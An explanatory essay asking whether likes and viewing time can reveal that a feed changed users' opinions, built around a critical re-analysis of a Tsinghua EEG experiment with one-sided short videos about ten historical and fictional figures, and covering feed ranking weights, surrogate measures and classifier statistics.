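# Can likes and watch time show that a feed has changed its users' opinions?

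## What likes, watch time and opinion ratings measure

Social media platforms choose and order the posts each user sees, and record which posts the user likes, answers, shares or skips, and how long they watch. These counts and durations are called engagement metrics. They cost almost nothing to collect, and researchers have often treated them as evidence of how a feed affects opinion. *Exploring the Impact of Opinion Polarization on Short Video Consumption* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of doing so. Some researchers measure how a person's clicks spread over content that shares one opinion. Others group users by the items they act on and use the distance between groups to measure polarization, the drift of people's views from the moderate middle towards the extremes.

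Likes and watch time are proxies, easily recorded measures that stand in for what people think. To test how good these proxies are, researchers have to change a feed, record users' behaviour, ask for their opinions, and compare the two. Several teams have run such experiments, but the results are easy to misread unless the reader is clear about what each one measures.

### How a feed ranks posts

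A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. An algorithmic feed uses a ranking system to choose and order posts, usually by predicted engagement, which is the estimated probability that the user will click on, like, reply to or otherwise engage with each post. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, says that in many cases the two strongest predictors are how often the user has engaged with similar posts and how often other users have engaged with the post in question.

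X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, so anyone can follow the procedure there. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then takes the user's past actions as input and estimates, for each candidate, the probability of a range of further actions. The list that X (2026) gives in the notes to its code includes liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, watching a video, sharing, lingering on the post and following its author. It also includes unwelcome outcomes: marking the post "not interested", or muting, blocking or reporting. The post's basic score is a weighted sum:

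score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which relays an analysis by Business Insider, reports that in August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, a reply or quote about 5, and a share by copied link about 20. If the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, the post scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. If it gives another post a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, that post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17. The second post ranks higher although the user is less than half as likely to like it, and people do reply to posts that annoy them.

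The weights multiply predictions, not counts of past actions, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned guide to X's code, explains. Rare actions need large weights partly because their probabilities are so small. Viewing time also counts, at 0.004 per predicted second, so a predicted minute adds 0.24, as much as a 48% chance of a like. By early December, the weight of a like had reached 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the code by a user called Mick.

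No term in the sum measures what the viewer thinks of the people or causes in a post, and platforms did not design it to. Cunningham says they rank by engagement because it keeps people coming back: in experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily active users in the long run than chronological ones. Cunningham also argues that engagement captures only immediate appeal. The tests that decide whether a platform adopts a new feature usually last one to two weeks and typically measure clicks, impressions and content quality, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper drawn from a workshop of platform staff and academics.

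### Two behavioural metrics and their denominators

The two metrics that matter most for short video have simple definitions, which Du and colleagues write as follows:

like rate = number of videos liked ÷ number of videos shown

viewing duration ratio = total viewing time ÷ (number of videos × duration per video)

Someone who sees 20 one-minute videos, likes 4 of them and watches for 15 minutes in total has a like rate of 20% and a viewing duration ratio of 0.75.

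Small differences in how watch time is defined can change the result. YouTube gives its creators an "average view duration", which it defines as the average minutes watched among those who stayed to watch. Suppose ten people are shown a one-minute video, four leave at once and six watch for 40 seconds. The average among those who stayed is 40 seconds, or two thirds of the video. The viewing duration ratio over all ten people is 240 ÷ 600, or 0.4. If a feed change drove more people away in the first second, the ratio could fall while the average view duration stayed the same.

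On a live platform, the like rate also depends on which posts the ranking system shows. If engineers improve the system's predictions, users see more posts of the kind they already like, and the like rate rises without anyone having changed their mind. A shift in the mix of topics can have the same effect. Separating changes in users from changes in the selection requires holding the selection fixed, for example by showing everyone the same test videos before and after a period of using the feed.

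### Asking people directly

In a sentiment rating, a person reports on a numbered scale how favourably they see someone or something. Du and colleagues asked for an "overall impression score" from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) for each of ten historical or fictional figures. Political scientists more often use the feeling thermometer, which asks people how warmly they feel towards a group, from 0 to 100. Two thermometer ratings can measure affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one. A voter who answers 80 and 25 has a gap of 55.

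To compare results on different scales, researchers divide the size of an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 2 degrees on a thermometer whose answers have an SD of 20 is an effect of 0.1 SD. A rise of 0.4 on a five-point scale with an SD of 0.8 is an effect of 0.5 SD. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d SD. That comes to 64 people per group for 0.5 SD, 1,600 for 0.1 SD and 6,400 for 0.05 SD.

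Opinion ratings are hard to use when effects are small, and on feeds they seem to be small. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom shift measures of attitudes, such as polarization, enough for typical experiments to detect. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) points out that surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than behavioural logs. Respondents can also guess what a researcher hopes to hear. These problems explain why many people would welcome likes as a measure of opinion, but they don't make likes a better one.

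### What "detecting" a change can mean

The claim that likes detect a change in opinion can mean that they identify which people changed, that they show a group changed on average, or that they show whether the group's opinion rose or fell. A metric can do one of these without doing the others. Suppose two groups of 100 people rate a politician. For a week, one group's feed shows only flattering videos of the politician and the other's shows only hostile ones. Both groups then rate the politician again. Everyone sees the same test videos before and after the week, and the like rates come from those videos.

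| | Flattering feed | Hostile feed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating before | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean rating after | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Like rate before | 20% | 20% |
| Like rate after | 15% | 15% |

Suppose also that a third group, whose feed nobody changed, went on liking 20% of the test videos. The fall to 15% is then decent evidence that a week of one-sided videos affected people, though perhaps only by tiring them of the subject. An analyst who had only the like records could tell the exposed groups from the unexposed one, but not which exposed group had come to think better of the politician and which worse. Nor could the analyst tell how far opinions had shifted, since boredom could produce the same five-point drop in people whose opinion had not changed. Du and colleagues recorded this kind of pattern, with the like rate falling after both favourable and unfavourable videos.

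Identifying which individuals changed their opinions is harder still, even with ratings. In a group of 100 people, a mean rise of 0.4 could come from 40 people going up a point while 60 stayed the same, or from 70 going up a point while 30 went down one. Telling these cases apart requires each person's answers before and after. Even then, one pair of answers is weak evidence about one person, who may say 3 on Monday and 4 on Friday without having changed their mind. Much of that noise cancels across 100 people, which is why experiments usually report averages.

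Average ratings can also hide changes in opinion. The mean rating across both groups in the table is 3.5 before and after, even though opinion moved in opposite directions in the two groups.

### Why a good predictor of opinion can miss a change in it

One seemingly strong argument for using likes to detect changes in opinion is that likes carry information about what people think. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used likes alone to predict, with good accuracy, whether Facebook users were Democrats or Republicans. If likes can reveal a person's politics, it seems they could also reveal a change in that person's politics.

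Political leaning is stable and differs a great deal between people, while the changes that a feed might cause are small. Suppose people's warmth towards a party has an SD of 20 degrees, and a month of some feed adds a personal shift with an SD of 2 degrees, unrelated to where each person started. The lasting differences then have a variance (the SD squared) of 400, and the shifts have a variance of 4, about 1% of the total. A record of likes that tracked the lasting differences perfectly and ignored the shifts entirely would still correlate almost perfectly with warmth across people. A high correlation across people is therefore no evidence that the record would change if someone's opinion did.

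*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* suggests that platforms check whether E[S | T = t], the average survey answer S for sessions of length t, rises with t. This is useful to know about satisfaction, but the same caution applies. The curve could rise entirely because contented people always have long sessions, and then a change that lengthened everyone's sessions need not make anyone more content.

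Medicine met this problem earlier, because trials often use a quick laboratory measure in place of a slow outcome such as death. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. When a large American trial tested two such drugs around 1990, the patients who took them died more often than those on placebo. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a stand-in measure, or surrogate, would have to satisfy. Write F for the feed a person received, L for their likes and O for their opinion afterwards. The central condition is

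P(O | L, F) = P(O | L)

The condition means that once we know a person's likes, knowing which feed they saw adds nothing to our estimate of their opinion. Likes must also respond to the feed and carry some information about opinion, or the condition would be useless. Together, these requirements mean that any effect of the feed on opinion must show up in the likes.

The example in the table breaks the condition about as badly as possible. We can assume for simplicity that everyone in both groups ends with a like rate of exactly 15%. Their expected rating is then 3.9 if they saw the flattering feed and 3.1 if they saw the hostile one, so the feed still makes a difference among people with the same like rate. A proxy can also meet the condition in one experiment and break it in the next, because another feed may change opinions in a way that likes do not reflect. This condition seems to me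 the hardest part of the case for behavioural proxies to establish, and correlations from ordinary platform data cannot show whether it holds.

### Single acts and general opinions

Attitude research gives a reason to expect the mismatch. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed studies in which people's stated attitudes had predicted their behaviour poorly. They argued that many of those studies had paired measures of attitude and behaviour that differed in the action, target, context or time they covered. The two measures correlate strongly only when they match on these four elements, a rule now known as the principle of compatibility.

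A like is a poor match for a general opinion because it is a specific action (one tap) on a specific target (one video) in a specific context (whatever else was on the screen). A question about someone's overall impression of Isaac Newton specifies Newton as the target but no action or context. Someone may like a video about Newton for its jokes. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys and could be approving of the awards, the artist or the dress.

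Many acts added together do better, because the accidents of each one tend to cancel. If every act has a correlation of r with the opinion, and the acts have nothing else in common, the sum of k acts has a correlation of

r√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

A single like that correlates with opinion at r = 0.2 is a very poor measure of it, but 25 such likes together reach a correlation of 0.71. A long history of likes can therefore reveal a person's politics even when no single like does.

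The proviso that the acts have nothing else in common matters a lot here. Boredom with a subject lowers the chance of a like on every video about it, and adding up more videos does not remove an influence they all share. A better index would subtract the like rate for hostile videos from the like rate for flattering ones, which would remove the effect of boredom and could reveal a change of direction. It would still fail if people liked both kinds less by the same amount.

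### AUC, a score for telling two classes apart

Some experiments test whether a classifier can tell from a person's data which of two feeds they saw. The usual score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person who saw one feed above a random person who saw the other, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

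In a hypothetical example, the ratings of three people from the flattering feed changed by +1, +1 and 0, and those of three people from the hostile feed changed by +1, 0 and −1. Pairing each person from the first feed with each from the second gives nine pairs. The person from the flattering feed has the higher change in five pairs, the two are tied in three, and the person from the hostile feed has the higher change in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (5 + 1.5) ÷ 9, or about 0.72. If the like rate fell by five points for all six people, every pair would be tied on that measure and its AUC would be 0.5.

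If the example also included three people whose feed nobody altered and whose like rate stayed the same, the same like data could be used for a different task, identifying who saw a one-sided feed. Each of the six exposed people had a larger drop in like rate than each of the three others, so the AUC for this task is 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the values, so if every rating change in the example were twice as large, the AUC for ratings would still be 0.72.

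## A week of one-sided short videos: what ratings, likes and viewing time recorded

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran a real experiment much like the invented one with the flattering and hostile feeds. Du and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, and Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) published a revised account in Scientific Reports, titled *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content in short video scenarios*. EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Between the two versions, the team grew from five authors to seven and renamed its treatment from "opinion polarization" to "content polarization". The new name is better because the researchers controlled the opinions in the videos and then measured what happened to the viewers' own opinions.

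### Ten figures and six days of videos

Du and colleagues wanted viewers to be able to change their minds, so they looked for figures famous or controversial enough to have videos both for and against them, but not so popular that participants would already hold strong opinions. They chose Thomas Edison, Christopher Columbus, Isaac Newton and Catherine the Great, four rulers and warlords from Chinese history (Qin Shi Huang, Xiang Yu, Emperor Wu of Han and Cao Cao), and two fictional criminals, Walter White of *Breaking Bad* and Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*. On average, participants rated their familiarity with these figures at 2.8 out of 5 before the week of videos and 3.2 after it.

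The team collected 16 videos about each figure from Bilibili and from Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and cut each to one minute. Three annotators rated the opinion in every video from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). Videos with an average rating above 3 counted as favourable and those below 3 as unfavourable.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 25 took part, 13 men and 11 women, all active users of short-video apps. Each received about $50. The researchers lost one person's data because of technical problems, which left 23 participants.

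In the first laboratory session, which took about an hour, participants wore electrode caps and watched 40 one-minute videos in random order. Twenty were about the ten figures, one favourable and one unfavourable for each. The other 20 were distractors, included to keep participants from guessing the study's purpose and adjusting their answers. The distractors came from SEED-IV, a collection built for emotion research. It has 72 film clips that tend to make viewers happy, sad or afraid, or leave them neutral, according to *SEED Dataset*, a web page by BCMI, the laboratory that built it. Participants had to watch the first 30 seconds of every video and could then skip the rest.

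They then filled in a 40-item questionnaire. Besides the overall impression score for each figure and the familiarity question, it had 20 distractor questions, such as how well Jackie Chan had performed in *The Accidental Spy*.

The next day the participants began six days of viewing on a web page built by the researchers, with buttons for "next", "previous" and "like". Each day they had to watch 30 one-minute videos in random order, one about each of the ten figures and 20 about other things. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose whether all six videos about a figure would be favourable or unfavourable. One person might see six flattering videos of Newton and six hostile ones of Columbus, while another saw the reverse. The researchers also sent a simple question each day about that day's videos, and all the participants answered correctly.

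This assignment has an advantage over giving each person a wholly flattering or wholly hostile feed, because a participant who rates everyone generously or presses "like" on almost anything will usually contribute to both sides of the comparison.

In the first laboratory session, participants answered the questionnaire after watching the videos. In the second, they answered it before watching any, so only the six days of viewing lay between the two sets of ratings. The team then repeated the EEG recording with another round of videos. The preprint is inconsistent about whether these clips were new, but the size of the collection suggests that they were. Two favourable and two unfavourable laboratory clips per figure, plus six of each kind for the two versions of the week, make exactly 16. After the experiment, the researchers explained its purpose and let each participant decide whether to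 allow the use of their data.

### Ratings followed the videos

Before the week, the figures randomly assigned to favourable videos had an average rating of 3.543 on a five-point scale, and those assigned to unfavourable videos averaged 3.533. After the week, the averages were 3.714 and 3.148, so the gap had grown from 0.01 to 0.57 points.

Du and colleagues report in the journal version that both changes were statistically significant. If the videos had no effect, a rise of 0.171 or more would occur by chance in about one in 22 experiments (p = 0.046), and a fall of 0.385 or more in about one in 43,000 (p = 0.0000235). They also report an effect size, r, of 0.308 for the rise and 0.484 for the fall. This r is on a different scale from the SD effects used for feed experiments. By a common rule of thumb, an r of 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one.

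The ratings of the two groups of figures moved in opposite directions, which makes the result more convincing than either change would be alone. If the participants had grown more critical over the week, or had used the scale differently the second time, both groups' ratings should have moved the same way. Ratings of the distractors, which had no videos that week, did not change significantly.

Unfavourable videos moved the ratings more than twice as far as favourable ones. Criticism may persuade better than praise, but the scale may also have contributed, since ratings averaging about 3.5 could fall by 2.5 points but rise by only 1.5.

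For eight of the ten figures, ratings rose after favourable videos and fell after unfavourable ones. The exceptions were Emperor Wu of Han and Michael Corleone. The three annotators agreed least about the videos on these two, and Du and colleagues suggest that those videos expressed less clear opinions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.251 for Emperor Wu and 0.270 for Corleone, compared with 0.728 for Columbus. The explanation is plausible, though agreement was also low for Xiang Yu (0.321), whose ratings moved as expected. Chance could also produce an exception or two, since each figure had about a dozen people in each condition.

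### Likes fell after both kinds of week

The like rate for videos about the figures fell significantly after the week. It fell whether participants had seen a figure praised or attacked, and in both conditions it fell for favourable and unfavourable videos. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions. They interpret the fall as a loss of interest in repeated videos about the same subject.

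As in the invented example, likes alone could show that something had happened but not which way opinion had moved. They also did not reflect the larger shift in ratings after unfavourable videos.

A related experiment supports the lost-interest explanation. In *EEG-SVRec*, which shares several authors with the experiment on the ten figures, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 30 students new accounts on a popular short-video platform. The students used the accounts for ten hours so that the platform could adapt to their preferences, then watched more videos in the laboratory. There they could like a video or swipe it away at any moment, and afterwards they rated each one on six five-point scales. Over 3,657 viewings, likes correlated with interest in the video (0.56), immersion in it (0.53) and valence, or how positive an emotion it produced (0.51). The share of the video watched correlated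 with interest (0.52) and immersion (0.50).

None of the six scales measured what the students thought of the people in the videos, so the study does not directly test whether likes measure opinion. It does help explain why likes would fall in both conditions. By the final laboratory session, each participant in the experiment on the ten figures had already seen eight videos about every figure. If likes depend mostly on interest, a ninth video about Columbus should get fewer likes whether the viewer has come to admire him or despise him.

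Zhang and colleagues also compared sessions that the platform had personalised with sessions of randomly drawn videos. Within the same few hours, the same students liked 35.9% of the videos in the personalised sessions and 21.4% in the random ones. The selection of videos caused this difference.

Viewing time was even less informative about the week of one-sided videos. The viewing duration ratio declined slightly after favourable weeks, and Du and colleagues saw no notable difference between the effects of favourable and unfavourable weeks. Because viewers had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video, the ratio could only range from 0.5 to 1. A viewer who would have left after three seconds and one who chose to leave at 30 seconds both count as 0.5.

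### What the brain recordings contained

The electrode cap measured voltages at 62 points on the scalp, 1,000 times a second. After removing interference and the traces of blinks and head movements, the researchers separated the signal into five frequency bands: delta (0.5 to 4 cycles per second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (30 to 50). For each electrode and band they computed a quantity called differential entropy:

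DE = −∫ P(f) log P(f) df

Here P(f) is the power of the signal at frequency f. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same formula, first normalise the power within each band so that it adds up to 1. The result is then high when the power is spread evenly across the band and low when it is concentrated around one frequency.

Research on emotion often uses the name "differential entropy" for a different quantity. *Unsupervised Pairwise Learning Optimization Framework for Cross-Corpus EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025), for example, uses it to represent the logarithm of the energy in a frequency band. For a signal whose voltages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it equals ½ log(2πeσ²). Doubling the signal's amplitude raises this quantity by log 2 but leaves the normalised version unchanged. If Du and colleagues also normalised the power, a high value in their data does not necessarily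 mean strong brain waves, although they describe it that way.

The researchers compared these values, recorded in the final session, with the kind of week each figure had received. Differential entropy tended to be higher in the delta band and lower in the gamma band after favourable weeks than after unfavourable ones. The researchers link delta waves to unconscious processing and gamma waves to memory and emotional response, and infer that hostile videos left people with more active recall and stronger emotions. This interpretation relies on earlier research about the bands, because the participants did not report what they remembered or felt while watching.

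Likes and viewing time were somewhat useful for sorting the recordings. The positive correlations between favourable weeks and EEG values were stronger for videos that the participant liked, particularly in the theta band at the front of the head. When participants watched more than 90% of a video, most electrodes had a notable positive correlation in the delta band. The paper concludes that engagement affects how visible the week's influence is in the brain signal.

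### Recovering the week from one person's data

Averages over about a hundred cases can differ clearly even when the individual cases overlap a lot, so Du and colleagues also tested how well each measure worked for one person and one figure at a time. They used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes.

Pairing each of the 23 participants with each of the ten figures gave the classifier 230 examples. Each example was labelled according to whether the participant had seen favourable or unfavourable videos of that figure during the week. The classifier therefore had to identify which kind of videos the participant had seen, regardless of whether their opinion had changed.

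Some versions of the classifier received likes, viewing duration ratios or both, from before and after the week. Others received the participant's two ratings of the figure, the EEG data, or a combination. Each pair had EEG recordings from four situations, a favourable and an unfavourable video before the week and the same after it. Each recording consisted of 30 time windows × 62 electrodes × 5 bands, or 9,300 numbers. The researchers reduced the resulting 37,200 numbers per pair to four by averaging over time and keeping only the alpha band at one electrode, FPz, in the middle of the forehead. They chose alpha and FPz because earlier research had linked both to emotion and higher mental functions, although the correlations in their own data had been in the delta and gamma bands.

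For the classifier itself they used XGBoost, a program for building decision trees. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rating after the week was 3 or lower, until the case reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a score. As Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, explain, the program adds trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by those before it, and sums their scores to make a prediction. The score of a leaf is

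w = −G ÷ (H + λ)

where G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the error over the cases in the leaf, and λ is a penalty that keeps scores small.

Suppose the program starts from a 50% chance for every pair and one leaf contains ten pairs, seven of them from unfavourable weeks. With the usual error function for two classes, the first derivative is −0.5 for each of those seven and +0.5 for each of the other three, so G is −2. Each second derivative is 0.25, so H is 2.5. If λ is 1, the score is 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57, which raises the estimated chance of an unfavourable week from 50% to 64%, compared with 69% without the penalty. The penalty is useful with so few examples because seven out of ten could easily be luck.

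The researchers used five-fold cross-validation because a classifier can score well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. They divided the 230 pairs at random into five parts of 46, trained the classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served once as the test, then averaged the results. Because they divided the data by pair, one participant's ten pairs could be split between the training and test data.

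The preprint reports accuracy, F1 and AUC for each set of inputs. Accuracy is the share of pairs the classifier labelled correctly. F1 combines precision (how many of the pairs given a label really have it) with recall (how many of the pairs that have the label received it). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Inputs | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.552 | 0.682 | 0.533 |
| Viewing duration | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.520 |
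| Likes and duration | 0.497 | 0.553 | 0.505 |
| Ratings | 0.592 | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| EEG | 0.641 | 0.682 | 0.672 |
| Ratings and EEG | 0.622 | 0.657 | 0.677 |
| Likes and EEG | 0.627 | 0.668 | 0.670 |
| Likes and ratings | 0.607 | 0.656 | 0.630 |
| Likes, ratings and EEG | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.687 |

Likes barely beat guessing, with an AUC of 0.533, while ratings and EEG did clearly better. Likes gave about 127 correct labels out of 230, ratings 136 and EEG 147, compared with about 115 expected from coin tosses.

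Likes and viewing duration together did worse than either alone, with an AUC of 0.505. Du and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfitted, learning chance patterns in the training examples, or that the inputs were irrelevant. Likes added little to the better measures. Adding them to ratings lowered the AUC from 0.662 to 0.630, though accuracy rose slightly. Adding them to EEG left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.670 (the preprint's text has 0.677, apparently by mistake). Likes improved the AUC a little only when added to ratings and EEG together, raising it from 0.677 to 0.687.

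Likes have a high F1 of 0.682 in the preprint, but if half the pairs had one label, a classifier that gave every pair that label would reach 0.667 without using any data. The preprint reports the same F1 for EEG, while the journal version gives 0.639, with EEG's accuracy and AUC unchanged.

Even ratings were far from perfect for classifying individual participants, although the average ratings had clearly moved apart. A five-point scale is coarse, and a participant who gave Newton a 4 both times gives the classifier almost no information. Ratings in this experiment could therefore show that the videos had changed opinion in a group, and in which direction, but they could not reliably show what any one person had watched.

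### How the authors read their results

In the preprint, Du and colleagues conclude that a week of one-sided videos significantly shifts people's judgments towards the opinion in the videos, and that ratings may reflect this effect more accurately than likes or viewing time. They also recommend using EEG, which they say can reveal "implicit impacts that users themselves might not be aware of". They warn that research which infers polarization from clicks and similar records may be inaccurate, because such behaviour does not necessarily reflect the effect on users.

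In the journal version, Du and colleagues give EEG more prominence, writing that brain responses detect exposure to one-sided content more effectively than either ratings or behaviour. EEG's advantage over ratings is 0.049 in accuracy but only 0.010 in AUC, whereas ratings outperformed likes by 0.129 in AUC. The comparison between ratings and likes is more useful for studying a feed outside a laboratory, because EEG requires an electrode cap and a rating can be collected with a single question.

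## How much the short-video experiment proves

In the Tsinghua experiment, average ratings changed with the videos people were shown, but like rates did not. A classifier was also better at identifying the week's videos from ratings than from likes. Du and colleagues infer that likes and viewing time are weak measures of how one-sided videos affect people. The averages are decent evidence for this, but the classifier scores are weaker evidence than they look.

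### The classifier looked for exposure, not for a change of opinion

The classifier's labels recorded what users had watched, so someone who watched six hostile videos about Columbus counted as an unfavourable case even if they thought no worse of him afterwards.

Even a perfect measure of opinion change could therefore score badly. Suppose the videos changed opinion in 40% of the pairs, always in the expected direction, and had no effect on the rest. A perfect measure would identify the week correctly in that 40% and have to guess in the other 60%, so its accuracy would be about 70%. Its AUC would be 0.82, because a favourable and an unfavourable case would tie whenever neither opinion had changed (0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons), and ties count as half. Ratings were only 59.2% accurate, with an AUC of 0.662. These scores do not show how much of the shortfall comes from errors in the ratings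 and how much from people who kept their opinions.

A measure could also do very well at this task without containing any information about opinion. Asking viewers "Did this week's videos praise Columbus or attack him?" would identify the week almost perfectly. EEG may have succeeded partly by detecting what viewers had seen. A viewer's brain could respond differently to a hostile clip after six similar ones, whatever the viewer thinks of Columbus, and Du and colleagues link the gamma band to memory. The journal version describes EEG as better at "detecting exposure to polarized content", which is an accurate description of the task. This doesn't show that EEG is better at detecting a change of opinion, or that it reveals effects viewers are unaware of.

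A more direct test would be to check whether participants who raised their rating of a figure also began to like more videos about that figure. The preprint does not report this comparison, but Du and colleagues put their data and code online, so other researchers could make it.

### How uncertain the scores are

The preprint gives no margins of error for its classifier scores, but its figures are enough to estimate them. The usual tool for an AUC is a formula by Hanley and McNeil. In the form used in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of severe lung failure, it is

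variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

A is the AUC, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases in the two classes. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random cases from the first class both rank above one random case from the second. Q₂ estimates the chance that one random case from the first class ranks above two random cases from the second. The formula includes Q₁ and Q₂ because each case takes part in many comparisons, so a single odd case can affect all of them.

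If each class has 115 independent pairs, the AUC of 0.533 for likes gives Q₁ = 0.363 and Q₂ = 0.371. The variance is (0.249 + 9.03 + 9.87) ÷ 13,225, or 0.00145. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.038, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.533.

| Measure | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.533 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Viewing duration | 0.520 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
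| Ratings | 0.662 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| EEG | 0.672 | 0.60 to 0.74 |

The results for likes are consistent with guessing, but also with a weak signal. Ratings did better than guessing. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap between ratings and likes runs from 0.03 to 0.23, so ratings probably did better than likes, though the size of the gap is very uncertain.

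An experiment with 23 people cannot show whether EEG or ratings is better. The gap between their AUCs is 0.010, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.11. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* that, when one test has an AUC of 0.80, a study needs between 909 and 3,709 participants per group to detect a gap of 0.02, depending on the type of data and how closely the two tests agree. That gap is twice the one between EEG and ratings.

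The accuracy scores are just as imprecise. The standard formula for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N), explained in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling*, gives intervals of 53% to 66% for ratings and 49% to 62% for likes. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found similar margins in simple experiments on predictions from brain images, about ten percentage points either way with 100 samples. Varoquaux also warns that the spread of scores across the folds of a cross-validation strongly understates the error. With margins this wide, chance could explain the small drop in AUC when Du and colleagues combined likes with viewing duration.

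All these intervals treat the 230 pairs as independent, although they come from only 23 people. Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, note that the Hanley-McNeil method suits only independent observations. Ten pairs from one very suggestible person are weaker evidence about people in general than one pair from each of ten people.

The size of the problem depends on how the participants differ. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) simulated experiments in which, as here, each cluster of measurements included both conditions. When the clusters differed only in their starting level, ignoring the clustering made real effects harder to detect. When the effect itself varied between clusters, ignoring that variation raised the rate of false positives from the intended 5% to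 as much as 20% to 50%. In the Tsinghua experiment, a habit of giving generous ratings would change a participant's starting level, while suggestibility would change the size of the effect, and it would be surprising if all 23 participants were equally suggestible.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the extents to which any two of a person's ratings followed the videos have a correlation of 0.1. With ten pairs per person, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so each interval becomes about 38% wider. The interval for ratings is then 0.57 to 0.76, and the interval for the gap between ratings and likes is −0.01 to 0.27. Because the second interval includes zero, the classifier scores alone don't firmly establish even that ratings did better than likes. Better evidence for that advantage is that the average ratings moved in opposite directions.

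The random division of the pairs raises a separate doubt about EEG, because the classifier could train on some of a person's recordings and be tested on others. According to *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, such overlap makes a classifier look far better than it would be on new people. The risk is greatest when all of a person's recordings have the same label, as in studies of a disease. Here each person normally contributed to both classes, so recognising the person would help much less. Still, the experiment did not test whether the EEG classifier works on new people.

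### A constant answer would have beaten the likes

The F1 of 0.682 for likes is barely above 0.667, the score for always answering "unfavourable" when the classes are equal in size. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and always giving that answer results in a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

The classes were probably not equal, which makes the comparison worse for likes. Individual ratings are whole numbers, so every average must be a whole number divided by the number of pairs. The averages for favourable weeks, 3.543 and 3.714, fit 105 pairs (372 ÷ 105 and 390 ÷ 105). Those for unfavourable weeks, 3.533 and 3.148, fit 135 pairs (477 ÷ 135 and 425 ÷ 135). That totals 240 pairs, or ten for each of the 24 original participants, so the averages seem to include the person whose data the researchers otherwise discarded. No way of splitting 230 pairs between the two classes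 reproduces all four averages.

With those proportions, a program that always answered "unfavourable" would have an accuracy of 56% and an F1 of 0.72. That F1 is higher than any in the preprint's results, including the 0.687 for the best combination of likes, ratings and EEG. The accuracy is higher than the 55.2% for likes and only three points below the 59.2% for ratings. The likes classifier was itself close to such a program, since its accuracy and F1 together imply that it gave roughly 85% to 90% of the pairs the same label.

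The AUC does not depend on class proportions, so it is the fairest of the three scores. Recalculating the intervals with unequal classes hardly changes them.

### What likes and viewing time had to work with

The web page recorded likes and viewing times throughout the six days, but the classifier did not use them. Du and colleagues say the classifier's behavioural data came from the two laboratory sessions, with two videos for each figure before the week and two after it. So a participant's like rate for Newton, for example, could only be 0, 50% or 100% in one session.

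This is very little information. If a single like has a correlation of 0.2 with opinion, as in the earlier example, the correlation is only 0.28 for two likes combined and 0.5 for eight. A platform may have hundreds of a user's likes on one subject.

There was a good reason to leave out the six days, however. During the week, one participant saw only praise of Newton and another saw only attacks, so a difference in their likes could simply mean that the flattering videos were more entertaining. In the laboratory everyone saw the same videos, which made the comparison fair but left a very short record. More laboratory videos per figure would have lengthened the record and improved the comparison.

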